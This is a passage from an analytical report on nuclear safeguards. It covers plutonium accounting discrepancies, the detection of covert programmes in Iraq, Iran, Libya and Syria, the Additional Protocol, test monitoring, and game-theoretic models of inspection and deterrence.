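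More balances also mean more false alarms. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a plant that has diverted nothing would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one in a year of twelve independent monthly tests. Keeping the yearly risk at 5 per cent would require a higher threshold for each test, which would raise the detectable monthly loss from 22 kg to over 28 kg, before counting the error in measuring the stock.

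Lyman argued that the world should accept more false alarms, as airline passengers did after the September 2001 attacks. The comparison is not very convincing, because a false alarm at an airport delays passengers a few minutes, whereas one at a reprocessing plant may stop production and cast suspicion on a government. Kuperman and colleagues also warn that operators who get too many alarms start to ignore them or switch the system off.

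### Discrepancies at real plants

Japan has long cooperated with the IAEA, yet its plants at Tokai had some of the longest-running accounting discrepancies. One plant makes reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium powders. Soon after it opened in 1988, operators noticed that plutonium was sticking to the inside of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which they handle the powder. Engineers developed a system to measure the residue without taking the boxes apart, but its measurements had an overall uncertainty of about 15 per cent.

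By 1994 the plant's MUF had grown to about 69 kg. Fifteen per cent of that is more than 10 kg, so the measurements could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity even if all the plutonium was in the boxes. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the boxes open, but the operator resisted. In May 1994 the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington advocacy group, made the dispute public. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* (1994) reported that the group asked the US State Department to seek the plant's closure.

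Japanese officials then confirmed that the plutonium had collected as dust in 17 glove boxes, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). The operator shut the plant and spent $100 million replacing the boxes. In November 1996 it announced that the material unaccounted for (MUF) was below 10 kg, though Kuperman and colleagues point out that this was still not below one significant quantity.

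Tokai also had between 100 and 150 kg of plutonium in scrap left over from decades of fuel research. For the most contaminated scrap, the measurement error was 10 to 50 per cent, compared with the IAEA's standard of 4 per cent. In 1998, after the problem had been public for several years, the operator agreed to a five-year programme to make the scrap uniform enough to measure properly.

The gap at Tokai's reprocessing plant was even bigger. In January 2003 the government announced that the plant had produced 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it began operating in 1977 (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). By April it had reduced the discrepancy to 59 kg. According to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003), 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 29 kg had decayed and 12 kg was probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes.

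According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the IAEA had agreed with Japan in 1996 to sample the waste and was confident that nobody had diverted any material. Lyman wondered how Japan could arrive at such exact figures for substances so hard to measure. Even by the government's account, more than seven significant quantities remained unexplained after 26 years.

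An audit published in February 2005 found 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for at Sellafield in Britain. The UK Atomic Energy Authority called this "within international standards" and saw no evidence of a real loss, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*. *Plutonium books don't balance* (Ball, 2005) quotes the weapons expert Frank Barnaby, who replied that Sellafield's managers could not have proved, if asked, that nobody had smuggled the plutonium out.

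An accident at the same site tested the accounting with a real loss. A broken pipe at THORP, one of Sellafield's reprocessing plants, leaked about 83 cubic metres of solution containing some 190 kg of plutonium. The accounting staff noticed an anomaly in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, and the plant confirmed the leak a month later. The staff did better than the safety detectors, several of which were not working. But even though nobody was trying to conceal the leak, they took far longer to notice it than any of the IAEA's target times for plutonium.

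Four years earlier, the plant's operator and Euratom, the European body that applies safeguards there, had described near-real-time accountancy at THORP as "fully operational". After the leak, the operator said its accounting system was not designed to track material in near real time.

Large errors can also go unnoticed until a plant has closed. When the fuel plant at Cadarache in France shut in 2004, its operator estimated that 8 kg of plutonium remained in the glove boxes. By October 2009, workers cleaning the plant had collected 22 kg, and the French Atomic Energy Commission expected the total to reach as much as 39 kg.

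There is no evidence that anyone stole or diverted plutonium in any of these cases, but the delays are still worrying given the time condition. It took years to establish where the Tokai fuel plant's plutonium had gone, while the conversion time for plutonium oxide is one to three weeks. If a state had taken some of it, the dispute over glove boxes would have given it ample time to build a weapon.

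### Seals and cameras as the IAEA's answer

The IAEA does not claim that accounting can meet its goals at these plants. Shirley Johnson, who once ran the agency's safeguards project at Rokkasho, acknowledged in 2006 that even an error of 0.7 to 0.8 per cent would leave the system far from detecting the loss of one significant quantity. At 0.7 per cent, a loss would have to reach 184 kg a year to be detected with 95 per cent probability. In 2009 she wrote that the IAEA required additional measures for this reason, and suggested that inspectors could carry out many of them on random visits at short notice.

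The case for this approach is that a diverter must remove the material from the plant as well as hide the loss in the accounts. Kuperman and colleagues describe seals on tanks of plutonium solution, which would reveal an unauthorised withdrawal, and cameras that film spent fuel on its way to the cutting machinery. A camera might reveal a theft of 8 kg that an 80 kg error in the accounts would hide.

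The same critics object that seals and cameras cannot cover many parts of a reprocessing plant, because there are too many pipes, valves and pumps. They consider seals and cameras a useful addition but no substitute for better accounts. It is also hard to estimate how much protection accounts, seals and cameras offer together. The statistical goal gives a figure for the chance of missing a loss, but the chance that a camera would miss one depends on the route the material takes and on whether someone has interfered with the equipment.

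Better accounts would require more accurate measurements, which have been slow to develop. Miller had hoped for smaller errors in the chemical process and in the measurement of waste. The IAEA's expected error for a reprocessing plant was 1 per cent in both 1990 and 2001. New detectors improved the measurement of clean plutonium, but they work poorly on the contaminated mixtures typical of waste.

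Cost and secrecy also limit what inspectors can do. At Rokkasho, the IAEA shares a laboratory with the plant's operator, which creates an opportunity for tampering. The standard safeguards agreement, quoted by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), requires the agency to avoid "undue interference" in peaceful nuclear activities and to protect commercial secrets. In 2004, inspectors arriving at Brazil's enrichment plant at Resende found large parts of it behind walls and covers, which Brazil said were there to protect its technology. Brazil and the IAEA agreed on access later that year.

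The team that designed the safeguards for Rokkasho called full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator the most important factor in their success. Relying on cooperation is a serious weakness in a system meant to catch cheats. A government that planned to divert plutonium could argue about glove boxes for as long as Tokai's operator did, and outsiders might not be able to distinguish it from a company trying to avoid a large bill.

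Where the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities, it may reduce its checks on declared material. The agency reasons that diverted material would need further processing before it could be used in a bomb, and that inspectors would find the secret plant doing the processing. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that the agency could find every such plant, and note that a state might send the material abroad for processing. An operator could also account for all declared uranium while enriching uranium that the state had never reported, and the accounts would not reveal it.

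## Finding undeclared sites and activities

On 27 November 1990 the IAEA announced that its inspectors had visited Iraq and could account for all the material under safeguards. A British minister repeated this in Parliament a week later (Hansard, 1990). Nobody has shown the announcement to be wrong. But within a year, inspectors with much wider powers had uncovered a secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb, part of it on the same site the IAEA had been inspecting.

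### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the NPT in 1969 and declared a research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors went there twice a year to check two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), these occupied little more than a quarter of the site. A former inspector recalls, in an account published by the American laboratory PNNL, that escorts took visitors to only two or three facilities. Earth banks 30 to 40 metres high, built to defend against air attack, also hid much of the site.

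After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear activities, and inspectors gained the right to go anywhere in the country without notice. According to a United Nations report on the first inspections, Iraq's declaration of 27 April dealt mainly with Tuwaitha. In June, inspectors acting on foreign intelligence photographed trucks carrying large pieces of equipment out of a military compound while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted in July that it had been enriching uranium.

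The equipment was for electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions and the lighter uranium-235 follows a tighter curve. The United States had used this method for its first bomb and then largely abandoned it as inefficient, so few analysts were looking for it. The Federation of American Scientists lists electromagnetic plants at Tuwaitha, Tarmiya and Sharqat, and two other sites for weapons work. Iraq was also developing centrifuges. According to exportcontrols.info, a website on nuclear trade controls, Iraq expected to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s.

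Even these inspectors took four years to learn about the most urgent part. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had supervised Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then disclosed that after invading Kuwait in August 1990 it had started a crash programme to make a bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel. So when the IAEA accounted for the uranium in November 1990, Iraq was already planning to divert it. Inspections were six months apart, and fresh fuel could be converted for use in a bomb in one to three weeks, so the accounts could have been accurate at every visit and still given no useful warning.

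The rules had not required anyone to look further. The standard safeguards agreement of 1971 gives the IAEA the right and the duty to apply safeguards to all of a state's nuclear material, but in practice it confined routine inspections to agreed points in declared plants. The agency could request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it needed grounds for one and had to consult the state. In Iraq it had only press speculation, and national governments held what little else was known. A state also did not have to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material entered it, so it could lawfully spend years building one in secret.

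In 1992, the IAEA's Board tightened these rules by asking states to report new plants as soon as they decided to build them. It also reaffirmed the agency's right to conduct special inspections. The agency found that North Korea's plutonium declaration was false and requested a special inspection there in 1993, but North Korea refused.

### The Additional Protocol

The broader remedy was the Additional Protocol, a second agreement that a state may sign with the IAEA. The Board approved the model text in May 1997. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes the protocol's purpose as providing assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities.

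The older agreement requires a state to report its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. The Protocol also requires it to describe every building on a nuclear site, its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research (even when no nuclear material is involved), its plans for the next ten years and any factories that make items such as centrifuge parts. The state must also report exports of specialised equipment, and the agency can ask the buyer's government to confirm the import. This gives inspectors more statements to compare. If one state reports selling centrifuge steel to a company that the other state never mentioned, the agency has grounds to ask about it.

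Inspectors can visit any part of a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection. They can also ask to take samples at places the state has not declared. These powers fall well short of a right to go anywhere at any time. The agency may not check the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and it must usually give the state a chance to explain an inconsistency first. The state can also restrict what inspectors see to protect secrets.

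The IAEA has argued that if inspectors had had this authority in 1991, they would have prevented most of Iraq's secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That is plausible, because they could have asked to enter any building there. The argument is weaker for Tarmiya and Sharqat, which had no declared nuclear site, so inspectors would first have needed a reason to go.

### What a cloth can pick up

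Work with uranium or plutonium leaves dust that is very hard to remove. Inspectors wipe surfaces with squares of cotton cloth and send them to laboratories in several countries, which search for particles of nuclear material and measure the isotopes in each one. A particle of uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about five trillionths of a gram but contains roughly ten billion uranium atoms, enough to tell natural uranium from enriched even when the cloth holds far more ordinary dust.

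The method had an early success in Tehran. In 2003 Iran acknowledged that a workshop called Kalaye Electric had made centrifuge parts, but said nobody had tested centrifuges with nuclear material. It did not let inspectors take samples there until August, after extensively renovating the building. The samples still contained enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted to such tests there between 1999 and 2002.

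Some of the particles were highly enriched, which could have meant that Iran had made weapons-grade material. Iran said they came from contaminated parts it had bought abroad. In 2005, after Pakistan had supplied components for comparison, the IAEA concluded that most of the evidence supported this explanation. A swipe shows that material was present, but not how much or, usually, when it arrived. Establishing where these particles had come from took two years, all of which counts as judgment time.

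Inspectors also have to know which surfaces to wipe. The Protocol provides for sampling air, water and soil across a wide area, which might help to locate an unknown plant, but the Board must first approve the technique and has never done so.

### Mapping the routes to a bomb

IAEA analysts decide where to look by mapping the ways a particular state could obtain weapons-usable material, a method called acquisition path analysis. A state with an enrichment plant might reconfigure it to enrich uranium to a higher level, divert low-enriched uranium to a hidden plant, or build an entire secret production chain from the mine onwards. The analysts estimate how long each route would take, given the state's industry and expertise, and list the signs each step might produce, such as purchases of special steel or vacuum pumps, unusual construction, and scientists who suddenly stop publishing.

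A secret programme that requires many steps gives outsiders several chances to discover it. If it had to complete five steps, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of at least one discovery would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. A state that diverts declared material skips some of those steps. The chances are also rarely independent, because a government good at hiding one step is likely to be good at hiding the others.

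New technology can remove a sign of undeclared activity. The older gaseous diffusion plants used around 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per unit of separative work, while modern centrifuges need about 50. Spread over a year, the 5,360 units needed for one bomb from natural uranium would take an average of 1.5 megawatts by diffusion and about 31 kilowatts by centrifuge. A small commercial building can use that much, so electricity use would be unlikely to reveal a centrifuge plant, even if cruder machines needed several times as much.

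Inspectors who visit every reactor on the same schedule, whatever else they know about the country, repeat the approach that failed in Iraq. Some governments, Russia's in particular, have nonetheless objected that tailoring inspections to each state gives IAEA staff too much discretion and may lead to unequal treatment.

### Which states have accepted the Protocol

On 30 June 2025 the Protocol was in force for 144 states, according to the IAEA. Of these, 138 had the comprehensive agreements that the NPT requires of states without nuclear weapons. Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). That would bring the total to 146.

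Several states without an Additional Protocol in force have significant nuclear programmes or ambitions. Argentina and Brazil, which both enrich uranium, had not signed one by the end of 2024, and neither had Egypt or Saudi Arabia. Algeria signed in 2018 but had not brought its Protocol into force, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Iran signed in 2003 but never ratified. It applied the terms provisionally until early 2006, and again from January 2016 until February 2021, when its parliament ordered it to stop, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

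According to Hiroshima for Peace, Brazil opposes making the Protocol a standard for all states, arguing that it is voluntary. Brazil and Argentina also inspect each other through a joint agency. Egypt has long objected to further duties while Israel remains outside the NPT. These positions may be sincere, but they leave inspectors with the weakest rights in some of the countries where they would most like strong ones.

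Where the Protocol is in force, the IAEA can eventually draw the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. In other states, it can draw conclusions only about declared material. For 2025, it drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others with the Protocol in force.

### Natanz, Fordow and who found them

Inspectors have rarely been the first to find a secret plant. On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington about a secret nuclear site at Natanz, which it described as a fuel plant. In December a Washington research institute, the Institute for Science and International Security, published satellite images and argued that Natanz was for enrichment. IAEA officials first saw the site in February 2003 and found a pilot plant close to operation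 and underground halls meant for some 50,000 centrifuges.

Iran had been working on centrifuges since 1985 and had been building the plant for about two years when the group spoke. It had broken its safeguards agreement by importing uranium and experimenting with it without reporting either, which inspectors pieced together only after the disclosure. The construction itself did not break the agreement, because Iran had not accepted the 1992 rule on early reporting and no uranium had yet entered the plant.

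Iran then accepted the stricter rule, but in 2007 it announced that it was going back to the old one. The IAEA said Iran could not make that change alone. By then Iran was building a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. It told the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009, apparently after learning that others knew. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France made it public. American officials said they had been watching the site for years.

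Inspectors arrived in October and found room for about 3,000 centrifuges but none installed. Iran said it had started work in 2007, but satellite images indicated construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. With first-generation machines, the plant would have needed about two years to produce one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium, but only five to seven months if Iran had diverted low-enriched uranium from Natanz.

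| Programme | Work began | How others learned of it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, electromagnetic enrichment | Early 1980s | Inspections after the 1991 war, with help from foreign intelligence | 9 years |
| Libya, centrifuges | Mid-1990s | Intelligence on a smuggling network and a ship seized in 2003 | 8 years |
| Iran, Natanz plant | About 2000 | Exiled opposition group, 2002 | 2 years |
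| Syria, reactor | About 2001 | Foreign intelligence, by 2007 | 6 years |
| Iran, Fordow plant | 2006 or earlier | Foreign intelligence, made public in 2009 | 3 years or more |

A covert breakout includes the time needed to build a plant, so these delays are less disastrous than they look beside a breakout time of months. Fordow went undetected for at least three years, but Iran expected it to start operating in 2011, so other governments still had well over a year to judge and respond. In Iraq the margin was much smaller, and it existed only because Iraq had started and lost a war for other reasons.

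Libya's case shows the value of trade data. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network was selling centrifuge parts to several countries, and American and British intelligence tracked a shipment to a German-owned vessel bound for Libya. Libya renounced its programme two months after the shipment was seized, and inspectors could then examine the programme with the government's help. Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections of Iraq, Libya and South Africa, describes a different route to disclosure in South Africa, where the government announced in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons and secretly dismantled them by 1991.

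Syria's reactor took much longer to confirm. Israel bombed the site in Deir ez-Zor province in September 2007, but the IAEA heard the American evidence only in April 2008. Inspectors found uranium particles there that June, but Syria then refused to let them return. They next gained access in August 2026, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad (Fayez and Dincel, 2026, *Syria grants IAEA access to Deir ez-Zor site*). The new authorities also showed them a second site. According to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026), the reactor had been nearly complete and could have produced material for nuclear weapons.

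An international inspectorate that relies on tips is affected by the motives of the people who supply them. Governments may hold back what they know to protect an informant, as they did for years over Fordow. Their information can also be wrong. In March 2003 the IAEA established that documents it had received from the United States, describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger, were forgeries. The agency needs its own inspectors and laboratories partly to test what others tell it.

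### A right that nobody has used

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any party can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory, including undeclared sites, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to reject the request, so an ally or two on the Council can't protect the accused state.

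The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land and can keep them outside the buildings for up to 108 hours afterwards, so about five days may pass before they get in. That is quick for arms control. The delay leaves time to move equipment, but chemical residues are harder to remove.

In almost thirty years no state has requested such an inspection, although the United States has repeatedly accused other parties of violations. Diplomats and scholars have offered several reasons. A government that makes an accusation may have to reveal how it got its information. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused can claim innocence. States with secret military sites or valuable chemical industries may fear that others will demand to inspect them in return. Governments can also raise their suspicions in private or choose a less confrontational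 procedure. Starting in 2014, the convention's inspectorate investigated chemical attacks in Syria through a fact-finding mission, without any state invoking the challenge procedure.

Some defenders of the procedure say that it deters cheating merely by existing. There is no good way to test this, since there would be no inspections whether the procedure was deterring cheating or states had given up on using it. The second explanation seems more likely, because there have been many public accusations and no requests for inspection. The IAEA avoids part of this problem because its own staff, rather than a rival government, ask for access, usually as a routine matter. Negotiators of a new agreement would do well to make short-notice visits routine from the first year, so that requesting one is not itself an accusation.

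### Listening for tests

A nuclear explosion is much easier to detect than an enrichment plant, because its effects cross borders. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories around the world, and more than 300 of these 337 facilities are working. The stations measure vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The treaty has never entered into force, because the United States, China and several other states that must ratify it have not done so, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

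Seismologists estimate the size of an underground explosion from its magnitude. A common formula for tests in hard rock is

$$m_b = 4.45 + 0.75\,\log_{10} Y$$

where *m_b* is the magnitude of the seismic waves that travel through the body of the Earth, and *Y* is the yield in kilotons of TNT. One kiloton therefore gives a magnitude of about 4.45. The network's designers aimed to detect one kiloton anywhere, and in many regions it can detect much smaller explosions. Geology, depth and deliberate muffling can all make a test look smaller than it was.

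The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The first, in October 2006, had a magnitude of about 4.1. That corresponds to a yield of about a third of a kiloton under the formula, though some estimates are closer to a full kiloton. The network was only about half built, but 22 seismic stations recorded the explosion and governments received a first automatic estimate within two hours. The 2009 test registered at 61 stations and the 2013 test at 94. The largest test, in September 2017, had a magnitude of about 6.1, or about 160 kilotons by the same formula.

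Analysts can use seismic waves to distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, but not to prove that the explosion was nuclear. For proof, they look for radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak out of the rock. A station in northern Canada detected it about two weeks after North Korea's 2006 test. No station detected it after the 2009 test, and detection took 55 days after the 2013 test. If the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty were in force, inspectors could settle a doubtful case by visiting the site, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council would have to vote for the visit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it.

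This good record applies to a late stage of a weapons programme. A state that tests a bomb already has the material and a device, so the test is detected after the breakout time has run out. A state also does not need to test a simple design. The United States dropped its first uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design.

### What "no indications" means

Sceptics are right that nobody can prove that a country contains no hidden plant, and the IAEA does not claim to. It reports that it has found "no indications" of undeclared material or activities, and treats that as a basis for its broader conclusion. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely inspectors would have been to find such material or activities if they existed.

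Suppose analysts believe, before an inspection campaign, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a state has a secret plant. If inspectors would find signs of such a plant 80 per cent of the time, and they find none, the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2.2\%$$

If inspectors would find signs just 20 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to about 8 per cent. Nobody can measure these detection rates for a real country, and repeating the same search helps little if the plant is somewhere inspectors never go. Still, the calculation shows why the same statement can be much stronger evidence about one state than about another.

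Iraq provides an example of each. The November 1990 announcement covered declared material, and the inspectors behind it had almost no chance of noticing the rest of the programme. By 1998 other inspectors had spent seven years searching the country with nearly unlimited rights. In a summary reproduced by the Acronym Institute, they found no indications that Iraq had succeeded in making a nuclear weapon, concluded that all its weapons-usable material had been removed, and listed questions that remained open.

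Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By 7 March 2003 they had carried out 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites, and the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence or plausible indication that the nuclear programme had revived. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later and found no such programme either. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that an Iraqi official working under the occupation gave an account that an IAEA official called consistent with the agency's findings. In this case, the inspectors' failure to find evidence after a thorough search was a better guide than the intelligence that several governments preferred.

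Such a finding also goes out of date unless inspectors keep looking, because an empty building can become a workshop within months. The IAEA (2026) reports that inspectors in Iran lost the Protocol's wider access in 2021 and most of their remaining access in June 2025, and that a year later they had still not seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. For 2025 the agency drew no conclusion even about the material that Iran had previously declared at several sites. If inspectors have almost no chance of finding a plant, their failure to find one leaves the original 10 per cent almost unchanged.

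## How much detection deters: the inspection game

A government may start a secret programme even if it expects inspectors to find it, provided it expects to be better off afterwards. Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this argument in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for the RAND Corporation, and again in a Foreign Affairs article, *After Detection – What?* (1961). The debate at the time was about a ban on nuclear tests, and mainly about how to detect secret tests. Iklé wanted as much attention paid to how a violator might "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction to detection.

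### What might follow detection

Iklé considered four consequences that could hurt a violator after detection, starting with world opinion. He expected little from it, because public memory is short and outrage abroad rarely leads to political or military changes that harm the violator. The public would also have to see the evidence as authoritative and impartial. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, describes how the Reagan administration failed to convince many of America's own allies in the 1980s when it accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia.

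The injured state might respond with sanctions or other political measures, but its government may care more about its long-term plans than about a violation that has already succeeded. Iklé also thought sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, which makes sanctions weakest against the governments most likely to cheat.

A third possibility was military restoration, in which the injured state does whatever it would have done without the agreement, such as resuming its own tests. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A violator gets ahead if it escapes detection and, if caught, is no worse off than it would have been without a treaty. Sometimes even restoration is unavailable. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and Roberts notes that it would not rebuild them in response to Russian cheating.

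That left measures that went beyond restoration, such as a military build-up large enough to leave the violator weaker than if it had complied. Iklé thought these would deter violations best, but they required a "double sacrifice" from the injured state. It would have to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. He expected opposition from people who feared that any military response would make nuclear war more likely.

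Roberts found that governments were better equipped by 2001. They had standing bodies to handle complaints and more experience with multilateral sanctions, which the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited with helping to move North Korea in the 1990s. The worst violators were also no longer superpowers. But treaties with many parties had created a new difficulty, because a violation may threaten only a few of those parties. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's. Roberts found few cases in which a violator returned to compliance without a change of regime, and concluded, five years before North Korea's first nuclear test, that the problem had hardly changed.

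### The deterrence condition

Iklé's argument can be written as a formula. Let *G* be what a state gains if it cheats unseen, *L* what it loses if inspectors catch it, and *p* the probability that they do. Both *G* and *L* are measured against what the state would have if it complied. Cheating then has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, and a state that cares only about this value will comply if

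$$pL > (1-p)G, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

| Loss if caught | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| Nine times the gain | More than 10% |
| Equal to the gain | More than 50% |
| One ninth of the gain | More than 90% |
| One ninety-ninth of the gain | More than 99% |
| Zero | No probability is enough |

The bottom row shows Iklé's case of restoration, in which the worst outcome for a violator is a return to the position without a treaty. A state then loses nothing by trying to cheat, however good the inspectors are. The IAEA's detection goal is 90 to 95 per cent. Detection that reliable would deter a state even if the penalty were only a ninth of the gain, but far less inspection would be enough if the penalty were severe and certain.

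Since the condition depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, the same inspection effort can be more than is needed in one country and too little in another. Suppose a state with a lot of foreign trade would lose nine times what it could gain if caught, while an isolated state would lose only as much as it could gain. A 30 per cent chance of detection in each would be three times what is needed to deter the trading state but too low to deter the isolated one. A chance of just over 10 per cent in the trading state and just over 50 per cent in the isolated one would deter both, for about the same total effort if effort is proportional to the chance of detection.

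Using this in practice would mean deciding officially how tempted each government is. Avenhaus and Krieger recall in *Inspection Games over Time* (2020) that IAEA administrators tried to avoid this by applying a single technical measure, the overall detection probability, to states with different incentives. The American statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

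### The cost of false alarms

So far, only violators lose anything. If inspectors also raise false alarms against innocent states with probability *a*, and the penalty is the same, a state that complies can expect to lose *aL*. Complying is better than cheating only if −*aL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, which gives

$$(p-a)L > (1-p)G$$

A penalty deters only to the extent that guilty states are more likely to suffer it than innocent ones. If the loss from punishment is nine times the gain from a violation and there are no false alarms, a detection probability just above 10 per cent is enough to deter. A false alarm rate of 5 per cent raises the required probability to 14.5 per cent, and a rate of 20 per cent raises it to 28 per cent. If the detection probability equals the false alarm rate, no penalty can deter a state, because it faces the same risk of punishment whether or not it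 violates the ban.

Yearly accounts at a plant the size of Rokkasho come close to that limit. They trigger an alarm about 6 per cent of the time after the theft of one significant quantity and about 5 per cent of the time without a theft. If those accounts were the only safeguard, the loss would have to be more than 80 times the gain to deter a theft of that size.

Inspectors can catch more violations by lowering the threshold for an alarm, but they will also accuse more innocent states. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, treats where to set such a threshold, for example on a seismic monitor, as a question of deterrence. At the same plutonium plant, the 132 kg threshold catches half of all losses of that size, so the penalty must be at least 1.1 times the gain to deter a violation. If inspectors lower the threshold to 80 kg, they catch 74 per cent of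 132 kg losses, and the penalty need only be 0.45 times the gain.

This gives some support to Lyman's view that the world should accept more false alarms. But the lower threshold also raises the false alarm rate to 16 per cent, and the formula leaves out the possibility that innocent states will withdraw from the treaty, or refuse to join, if they expect false accusations to harm them more than membership benefits them.

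One remedy is to investigate before punishing. In Avenhaus and Krieger's model, inspectors always clear up a false alarm, so an innocent state bears only the burden of the inquiry. If that burden equals half of *G*, the penalty is 9*G* and the false alarm rate is 5 per cent, the detection probability needed for deterrence falls from 14.5 to 10.25 per cent. But an inquiry adds to judgment time, and the inquiry into the Tokai fuel plant's plutonium took years.

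Treaties can also discourage false accusations by penalizing the accuser. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), a state whose inspection request fails under the test-ban treaty may have to pay for the preparations and may lose the right to make further requests. These penalties protect innocent states, but they also give governments a reason to keep well-founded suspicions to themselves, which lowers *p*.

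### Few inspections, many chances to cheat

Inspectors cannot be everywhere, so they must choose when to look, and a state that can predict their visits will cheat between them. Melvin Dresher of RAND studied this problem in the early 1960s in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. He considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests, and a state that knows how many inspections remain.

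A small version of the game can be solved by hand. There are two periods, and the inspectors can make only one visit. The state plans one violation, and the inspectors catch it only if they visit in the same period. The gain and the loss are both 1. If the inspectors always came in the same period, the state would cheat in the other, so they have to choose at random. Let *x* be the probability that they visit in the first period.

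- If the state cheats in the first period, it can expect (1 − *x*) − *x*, or 1 − 2*x*.
- If it waits, it sees whether the visit takes place. With probability *x* the visit is over and the state can safely cheat for a gain of 1. Otherwise the visit is still to come, and the state complies and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth *x*.

The state will choose whichever option is worth more, so the inspectors do best by making the two options equally valuable. That means 1 − 2*x* = *x*, so *x* is 1/3. The state's expected gain is then 1/3, compared with 1 against a predictable schedule. If the loss is nine times the gain, *x* is 1/11 and the state's expected gain is 1/11 of *G*.

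*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends this solution to any number of periods, visits and planned violations. *The Upper Risk of an Inspection Agreement* proposes using the value of such a game to compare draft treaties.

Even with random timing, the state in this example can expect to gain from cheating, because it can wait until the inspectors have used up their visit. Von Stengel mentions, as a possible extension, a treaty that sets an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number. In the example, the inspectors could toss a coin before each period to decide whether to visit. They would still make one visit on average, but an early visit would no longer guarantee that the state could cheat undetected in the second period. With even odds of detection and equal stakes, cheating would have an expected value of zero in either period, and slightly more frequent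 visits would make that value negative. The drawback is an unpredictable budget, since the inspectors would have to pay for two visits a quarter of the time.

### Announcing the odds

Dresher treated the inspector's loss as the state's gain. The mathematician Michael Maschler objected in 1966 that the two sides are not complete opponents, because a violation is bad for the inspector even if it is detected. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter of Avenhaus and Canty's 1996 book on verification, points out that both sides also want to avoid false alarms.

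Maschler showed that the inspector can then benefit from announcing a strategy and sticking to it. The inspector publishes the odds of a visit but keeps the date secret, and uses a device such as a roulette wheel to prove that the choice is random.

Suppose that in the two-period example a detected violation is half as bad for the inspectors as an undetected one. If the inspectors make no commitment, each side has to guess what the other will do. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own plan, the state cheats in the first period two thirds of the time. It sometimes waits and cheats after a visit instead, which brings the total chance of a violation to 7/9.

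If the inspectors instead commit to visiting in the first period with a probability just over one third, the state does better by waiting. It then cheats only if the visit has already happened, so the chance of a violation falls to about one third. The inspectors' expected loss also halves, while the state's expected gain stays about the same.

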